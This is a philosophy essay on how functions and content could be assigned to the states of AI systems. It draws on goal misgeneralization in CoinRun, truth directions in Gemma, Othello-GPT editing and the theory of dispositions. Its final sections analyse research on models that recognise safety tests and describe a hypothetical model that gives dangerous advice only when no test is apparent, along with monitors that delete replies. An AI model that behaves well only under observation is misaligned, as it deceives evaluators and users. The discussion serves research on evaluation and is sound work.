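A heart pumps blood to the rest of the body, which feeds and repairs the heart. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax it burns and draws in fresh air. But a flame doesn't make distinct parts with different jobs, so nothing in it has a function. Like García-Valdecasas and Deacon, Mossio and his co-authors look at what an organism is doing now. They also offer an explanation of why a heart is still there, since it would soon die if it stopped supporting the body that supports it.

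Most AI models don't meet the second condition. A file of weights stays the same when nobody runs it, and it lasts just as long whether the model produces nonsense or good answers. People supply the electricity and replace broken chips, and none of the network's calculations rebuild the hardware that performs them.

A hypothetical agent comes closer. It sells gardening advice, uses the proceeds to rent the servers it runs on, restarts its processes when they crash and restores damaged files from backups. If the state that tracks its bank balance stopped working, the agent would miss a payment and the server company would delete it, along with that state. The agent is a reasonable candidate for a system whose parts help to maintain one another, but the contents it supports would be rather narrow. The state would be about the bank balance, and R would be about rain only to the extent that good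 advice about rain brought in money. An ordinary chatbot, which people maintain, would have no contents of this kind, even if it answered the same questions equally well.

Someone could enlarge the system to include the business that runs the chatbot, since the chatbot earns money that pays the engineers who maintain it. But the espresso machine in a café also earns the money that pays for its repairs. If that is enough, the account covers most profitable equipment, and its treatment of AI is close to that of the retention proposal, with profit in place of renewals. It would also depend on an organisation made up largely of people and their plans, which makes it doubtful that the content belongs to the AI system rather than to the business.

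### Goals of its own

R could contribute to the agent's own goals, but we would need a way to find out what those are without asking its owner. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that has set the best price for its product counts as an agent, because it would set another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

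Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. The experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start choosing left. They could also leave the cheese alone and make the ice worse, so that the mouse goes the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. It would then do best by choosing left in order to slide right.

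The mouse's choices depend on both the ice and the cheese. To separate ends from means, the experimenters can break the connection between the mouse's position and its meal, for instance by feeding it the same amount wherever it goes. If changes to the ice then stop affecting its choices, the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into algorithms that use the results of such interventions to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

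The test's main advantage for a theory of function is that it doesn't depend on the system having users, ancestors or offspring. Once an experiment has shown what a system pursues, a component's function could be whatever it contributes, or would contribute, to that goal. An agent with goals its owner doesn't share would pose no special difficulty.

Many AI systems fail the test, though. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't adapt, because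 its weights are fixed.

The gardening agent might pass even with fixed weights. Suppose someone swaps the labels on its taps, so that the command to open one now closes it. The agent sees from a moisture sensor that the soil is drying out, tries the opposite command, and uses that one for the rest of the session. It has adapted its policy to a change in what its actions do, so R can have a function in helping it keep the soil moist. An agent that kept sending the old command would fail, even though its R might be identical.

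Including the creation process would let more systems pass. The model that already answered every question about capitals correctly would count as adapting when considered together with its training process, because that process would have corrected any wrong answers. But the goal would then belong to the model and its training process combined. A reader of *Discovering Agents*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, commented that people normally think of agents as physical objects and would find it odd to count a thing together with the process that made it. The network that came about by chance would have no goal unless it could adapt by itself.

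### What later work has made of the test

In the same discussion, another reader objected that applying the test requires first deciding what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representing the agent's influence on the world. The reader asked whether a spinal reflex would count, or an ant's decision to fight. One of the paper's co-authors replied that a human reflex would be different if people had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He also conceded that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in a real environment, and said the test is mainly useful for clarifying the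 concepts. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the journal version, adds that the method starts from a given set of variables and relies on certain assumptions.

Some of the same researchers have since moved from a yes-or-no test to a measure of degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal. This is easier to apply to a finished model, because it doesn't require changing how the world works. But it loses the distinctive feature of the original test, which separated the rock from an agent by what each would do if the pipe were wider.

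Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) bears more directly on content. It proves that an agent that continues to do well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. So a system that passed a demanding version of the test would have inner states that match the causal structure of its surroundings.

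That might suggest that goals presuppose content. A contributor to the online discussion *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* similarly suspects that whenever it is useful to regard a thing as having a purpose, we can also regard it as having beliefs. But even if goals and contents always occur together, we might still be able to define one without mentioning the other. The description of the mouse's choices, for example, doesn't mention what its brain states are about. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a robust agent will contain a model. This is useful for a theory that defines content by its contribution to goals, because the model is a likely place to look for states with content.

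The mouse also has to be aware of the change, which is a problem because awareness sounds like a state with content. Kenton and colleagues note that the mouse could become aware by going through the experiment many times and learning from the results. Experimenters can arrange that without assuming anything about what its states mean. With a language model, they could instead type that someone has swapped the labels on the taps. If the agent then changes its commands, we have learned how it responds to a sentence. To treat the sentence as having informed it about the taps, we'd have to assume that its states can already be about taps. Experimenters who want to use goals to explain content should therefore let the agent learn about the swap from what happens to the soil.

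The experimenters also have to decide which variables to include. If they include only the commands, the taps and the moisture sensor, the test may show that the agent's goal is a high sensor reading. To find out whether its goal is moist soil, they would have to add the soil's moisture as a separate variable and make it differ from the reading, perhaps by moving the sensor into a pot of wet sponge and giving the agent a camera to see the beds. An agent that kept watering the beds when it saw them wilting, despite the high reading, would be pursuing something beyond the reading. The choice of variables limits what the experimenters can discover, but it doesn't determine how the agent responds.

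## Which of the many circumstances a machine can meet fix its functions?

The gardening agent works only on gardens, whereas a general-purpose language model may, within an hour, answer a question about tax, write a ghost story, play a character in a game and run a program for an engineer. A state that helps with one of these jobs may hinder another. Most organisms have a usual habitat, even if it is hard to define, but it is far from obvious what a model's would be. Even if we knew what a model's parts had to contribute to, we would still have to decide in which circumstances they had to do so.

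The four obvious candidates are the circumstances the model met in training, those it meets in actual use, those close to its present situation, and all the inputs it could possibly receive. The same state in the same network can have different functions depending on which we choose.

### One state and three kinds of work

Suppose a model has an activation, T, that is high when the model is processing a true statement and low when the statement is false. People use the model for factual questions, for fiction and for one-sided persuasion, such as advertisements. We measure T's benefit by how much it changes the chance that users get what they want. T raises this chance by 0.30 for factual questions. It lowers the chance by 0.05 for fiction, because characters occasionally know more than the plot allows, and by 0.20 for persuasion, because the model keeps adding qualifications that advertisers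 don't want.

A propensity theorist could average these figures over the model's work. If 60 per cent of the work is factual, 30 per cent is fiction and 10 per cent is persuasion, the average benefit is

0.6 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.145,

so tracking truth is a function of T. Then the model becomes popular with advertisers, and the shares of factual work and persuasion change places. The average is now

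0.1 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.105,

and T has lost its function. If fiction stays at 30 per cent, this happens when factual work falls below 31 per cent of the total. The network itself is unchanged. T still responds to the same statements and still has the same effects on what the model writes.

The vole's reflex similarly lost its function when the hawks died out. But a model's work can change overnight, and two copies of it can do different work at the same time, one in a library and the other in an advertising agency.

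This is awkward for a theory of content. Suppose a woman asks the model whether it rained in Lisbon. Whether T is about anything during her conversation would depend on how many other people were asking the model for advertisements that week. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* also appeals to actual use, but it doesn't need an average, because it allows a system to have several deployment functions at once. Tracking truth would then be T's function in factual answering, regardless of how many people were asking for advertisements.

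That is more sensible, but it requires a way of dividing work into tasks. A lawyer's closing speech and a shampoo advertisement are both one-sided, but a false statement could do the lawyer much more harm. If we treat these as separate tasks, we may also have to separate shampoo advertisements from medicine advertisements. Eventually every conversation becomes its own task, and T has a function whenever it happens to help.

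The training circumstances are more stable, because nothing the advertisers do can alter them. A forward-looking theorist could hold that T has its function if it would help in circumstances like those of training, whether or not its effects during training shaped it. However, the network that came about by chance had no training, so this theory would give its states no functions, and avoiding that result was one of the main reasons for leaving history out. Training also has several stages, and T's average benefit could be positive in one and negative in another. Pre-training text contains many novels and advertisements, whereas fine-tuning may consist mostly of helpful answers.

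Averaging over all possible inputs would avoid having to choose among them, but the average benefit of T, and of every other state, would be practically zero. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10 to the power of 5,000 possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and T makes no difference to whether anyone gets what they want from gibberish. If a state instead had to help on just one input to have a function, almost every state would have almost every function.

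Nanay's modal theory considers the nearest possible worlds in which T carries information about truth, and doesn't average over them. While the woman is asking about Lisbon, those worlds differ from ours only trivially, so she is still asking about Lisbon in them. T helps there, so tracking truth is its function. If another user is ordering an advertisement, he is still ordering it in the nearest worlds and T hinders the task, so tracking truth is not T's function in his conversation. The shares of work affect how many conversations of each kind there are, but not the verdict in either case. If someone asked for the facts about a kettle and then for an advertisement for it, T would lose its function halfway through the conversation.

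Nanay could reply that anyone interested in what T can do should keep the network fixed and let its surroundings vary. But adding worlds with factual questions doesn't remove the worlds with advertisements, which remain closer. Artiga's example of the damaged retina raised the same difficulty. Nanay would have to exclude the worlds with advertisements altogether, and only an interest in factual answering seems to justify that.

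| Circumstances that count | Verdict when work is mostly factual | Verdict when work is mostly persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Depends on the training mix | The same, since the training mix is the same |
| Actual use, averaged | T has the function | T lacks the function |
| Close to the present situation | T has it in factual conversations only | T has it in factual conversations only |
| All possible inputs, averaged | T has practically no benefit | T has practically no benefit |

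### The coin at the end of the level

We stipulated what T does, but in a real system researchers may discover what a state does only by changing the circumstances. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The training levels varied too much for the agent to memorise a series of moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

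Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

The agent did sometimes get the coin. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin, though the coin had little influence on where it went.

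Something in the network, D, must have kept the agent heading to the right. Training rewarded this because it led to the coin. A historical theorist can therefore say that D has the function of bringing the agent to the coin, and that D fails when the agent runs past a coin. Similarly, if someone used a magnet to draw Dretske's bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, a historical theorist would say that the bacteria's own tiny magnets had misled them.

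The agent's dispositions suggest a different conclusion. When the experimenters separate the coin from the end of the level, the agent keeps going to the end. The reasoning that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse and its cheese implies that the agent's goal is to move right and that the coin is irrelevant. D serves that goal perfectly, so the agent makes no mistake when it runs past a coin.

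A propensity theorist could instead take collecting coins as the benefit and the levels with randomly placed coins as the circumstances. D would still have a function, because an agent that runs right collects the coin in over half of those levels and one that stands still collects none. But the function would be to move the agent, not to carry information about the coin's location, because D carries hardly any such information in those levels.

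An agent's history may also leave open a question that its dispositions settle. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. In training, every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, so the record of rewards doesn't show whether colour or shape was the target. A historical theorist could try to discover which feature did more to shape the weights, or could accept that the target was yellow lines and that the second maze contained none.

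Even parts trained by the same rewards can have different dispositions. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was touching the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, whereas it would have stayed there if the actor had been following the critic's estimate.

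Their other experiments make it doubtful that we can identify the training circumstances by how often they occur. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Those levels would barely affect an average over all levels, but an agent that ignored the coin in them could lose its reward, so they had a disproportionate effect on the weights. A historical theory should therefore emphasize the circumstances that changed the network more than the most common ones.

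Rohin Shah and colleagues found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere. So an agent's dispositions can extend well beyond the circumstances of its training, and testing it only in those circumstances would not show whether they do.

### When a sign of truth reverses

Language models provide a comparable case, and it concerns a state much like T. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3, a language model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, together with each of the two answers, and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then found a direction in the activations, which is a weighted sum of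 many of them, on which true answers scored higher than false ones. For each question, they calculated

margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer,

and added up the results. A positive total means that the direction separates truth from falsehood correctly.

Next they placed a short exchange before the questions, in which a user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a couple of examples, the total became negative, meaning that false answers now scored higher than true ones on the direction that had seemed to represent truth.

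This resembles what happened in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. In ordinary conversations, the true answer is nearly always the one the model should give. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction had tracked which answer was called for and had matched the truth only because the two usually coincide. They therefore looked for a more robust direction using data that included opposite-day questions. This was a little like adding some randomly placed coins to CoinRun, except that it improved the researchers' measurement without changing the network.

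The new direction remained fairly steady for general science questions, but it still reversed for some others. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. In each case, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma hadn't written the replies attributed to it in these conversations. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt made clear that it was a story.

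Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states may be adapting to a role the conversation suggests. If the direction has the function of tracking truth, the model was misrepresenting the facts about chakras. If it has the function of tracking what is true according to the character the model is playing, the direction was working well. The measurements fit both descriptions. They also complicate the example of T, because we assumed that T tracked truth equally well in every kind of work and only its usefulness varied. In an actual model, what a state tracks may vary too.

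### Editing a state and leaving the input alone

Lampinen and colleagues' direction is a probe, a separate program that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, points out that a probe might recover only the input from the activations and compute the rest itself. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as it should.

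An early and influential experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players trap and turn over each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. The model could not just have memorised games, because the error rate was still 0.02 per cent when the training data left out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

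Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. They then used the probe to edit the activations, changing them by small steps according to

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x stands for the activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one square altered, and α sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the probe reads a black disc, say, where there had been a white one. The list of moves in the input stays the same.

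If the network uses these activations to track the board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, and it did. It averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions it made before the edit. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a simpler code, in which the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Researchers can change the network's moves by simple vector arithmetic on its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of a model that updates its internal record as the state of affairs changes.

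This kind of experiment helps a counterfactual theory a great deal. The primatologists in *A Modal Theory of Function* could only compare similar fights between baboons, but researchers can run a network twice on the same input with only one state changed. This is close to the small departure from actual events that David Lewis meant by the nearest possible worlds. The impossible boards depart further from actual events, since neither training nor any legal game could have produced them.

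But an editing experiment can't determine which effects are functions and which are errors. After the edit, Othello-GPT may propose a move that is legal on the altered board but illegal in the actual game. We naturally say that the edited state misrepresents the board, because we take the actual game as the standard. Someone could also describe the state as a switch that determines which moves come next, and say that it worked as it always does. Both descriptions fit the results.

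Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on championship games. Its predictions depended on many squares that have no bearing on whether a move is legal, presumably because strong players consider the whole board. Giving a low probability to a legal but foolish move would be a mistake if this version's task were to predict legal moves, but not if its task were to predict how experts play. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could look at how edits affected the first network and guess what it was trained to do. This is encouraging for forward-looking theories, because the guess wouldn't rely on knowledge of the network's past. But the player would still have to decide which of the network's effects to treat as its task.

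The same is true of T. Researchers could remove it and find that factual answers got worse and advertisements got better. They could even measure T's benefit as +0.30 for factual answers and −0.20 for advertisements, but they would not discover from this which of these effects T is for.

It is also risky to generalise from one edit. Lampinen and colleagues report that adding the same direction to a model's activations can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a feature of many simpler networks that would lead us to expect this. The possible inputs to such a network fall into a large number of regions, and within region k the output is

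f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ,

where the numbers in Aₖ and bₖ are constant throughout the region but may be different in the next. A small example is a network whose output is t − c when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If c is 0, raising t from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. If the context raises c to 5, the same change in t has no effect at all.

Freeborn argues that networks often have a patchwork of abilities, each reliable within its own range, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. He leaves language models for separate treatment. If they are similar, T might have one function in some conversations and another elsewhere, and experiments could help find where the change occurs. A forward-looking theorist could then divide up circumstances without relying on our names for tasks. But there are vastly more regions than tasks, and a border between two regions need not affect what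 a state is for.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

A thing can have a disposition that fails to show in the circumstances that ought to reveal it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers once hoped to define dispositions with a simple conditional, on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in C. A fragile glass in thick packing material is a counterexample, because the packing masks its fragility, just as cling film masks a sugar cube's solubility.

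C. B. Martin's counterexample was an electrical device that senses when something is about to touch a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but nobody who touches it will get a shock. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. He imagines a sorcerer ready to cast a spell that would make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anything struck it. The glass is exactly like others from the same factory, so Lewis thinks it must be as fragile as they are.

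An instruction can either mask a language model's disposition to answer truthfully or remove it. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot never to contradict a customer, and the chatbot agrees with one who says that the Earth is flat. T may still be low for that statement, while later processing prevents it from influencing the reply. The disposition is then masked, like the fragility of the glass in its packing. Or the instruction may change T itself, so that it is high for that statement, which is more like the wire that goes dead. The customer reads the same reply in both cases, but a probe could distinguish them. On opposite day, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues first found did reverse, which looks like the second case. But if that direction had only ever tracked the answer that was called for, it was still doing so, and it had no truth-tracking disposition to lose.

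We also have to decide what has the disposition. The instruction doesn't change the weights, and the model will answer truthfully again once the company deletes the instruction. If the weights have the disposition, the instruction is outside interference, like packing material. If the model as it runs has the disposition, the instruction is part of what has it, because the instruction is already in the model's activations.

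Lewis's definition says, roughly, that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, B and the blow would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass meets this definition because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. Researchers can test a network in a similar way, by holding an altered state in place. When Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT at one layer, the next layer partly restored the original board, using information from before the edit. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer, so that the altered state lasted long enough for its effects to appear. This method helps less with masks, such as packing that protects a glass. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break.

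Safety tests raise the problem in practice. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. A model might give dangerous advice to ordinary users but not when the prompt contains signs of a test, and testers who relied on the simple conditional would conclude that it was harmless. Lewis considered the possibility that a thing might "see" a blow coming and change before it landed. A language model can do this by ordinary means, because the signs of a test can come before the question in the prompt.

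They could describe the disposition more precisely, as a disposition to give dangerous advice when a question shows no signs of being a test. That description is accurate, but an obvious test can never trigger the disposition. They would have to disguise the test, or find and suppress the activations that respond to signs of a test.

In this case the protection comes from inside the model, whereas the sorcerer protects the glass from outside. Sungho Choi argues that an object isn't fragile if it has a built-in mechanism that would remove its fragility whenever something struck it, though several others have criticised this view. Choi's conclusion seems right for a model with a built-in check that prevents dangerous advice in every conversation, but wrong for one whose check operates only during tests, since ordinary users would still get the advice. Whether we say a model is disposed to give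 dangerous advice therefore depends on how many of its circumstances the check covers.

A separate monitoring program that cuts off dangerous replies is more like the sorcerer. A monitored copy of the model and an unmonitored one are exactly alike, so on Lewis's view they have the same dispositions. Yet their states may have different functions, because functions depend on surroundings. A state that shapes the end of a reply contributes nothing if the monitor always deletes that part.

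David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. This definition doesn't need to identify masks or finks. The glass counts as fragile because it would break in most of the cases where something strikes it, even if a sorcerer intervenes in a few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to say what the proportion is, since there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others. A language model with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so we could count them. But we would have to give almost no weight to the gibberish, and then decide whether to weight the rest 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, or the reverse.

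One could argue that T keeps its function in the advertising agency and that the order for an advertisement masks its contribution, much as a healthy heart keeps its function in a patient dying of liver failure. But perhaps writing advertisements is a different job, for which T is no use. An editing experiment couldn't settle whether T is supposed to help with advertisements, though it could show whether the network, while writing one, blocks T's influence or puts T to some other use, such as avoiding claims that a reader could easily check.
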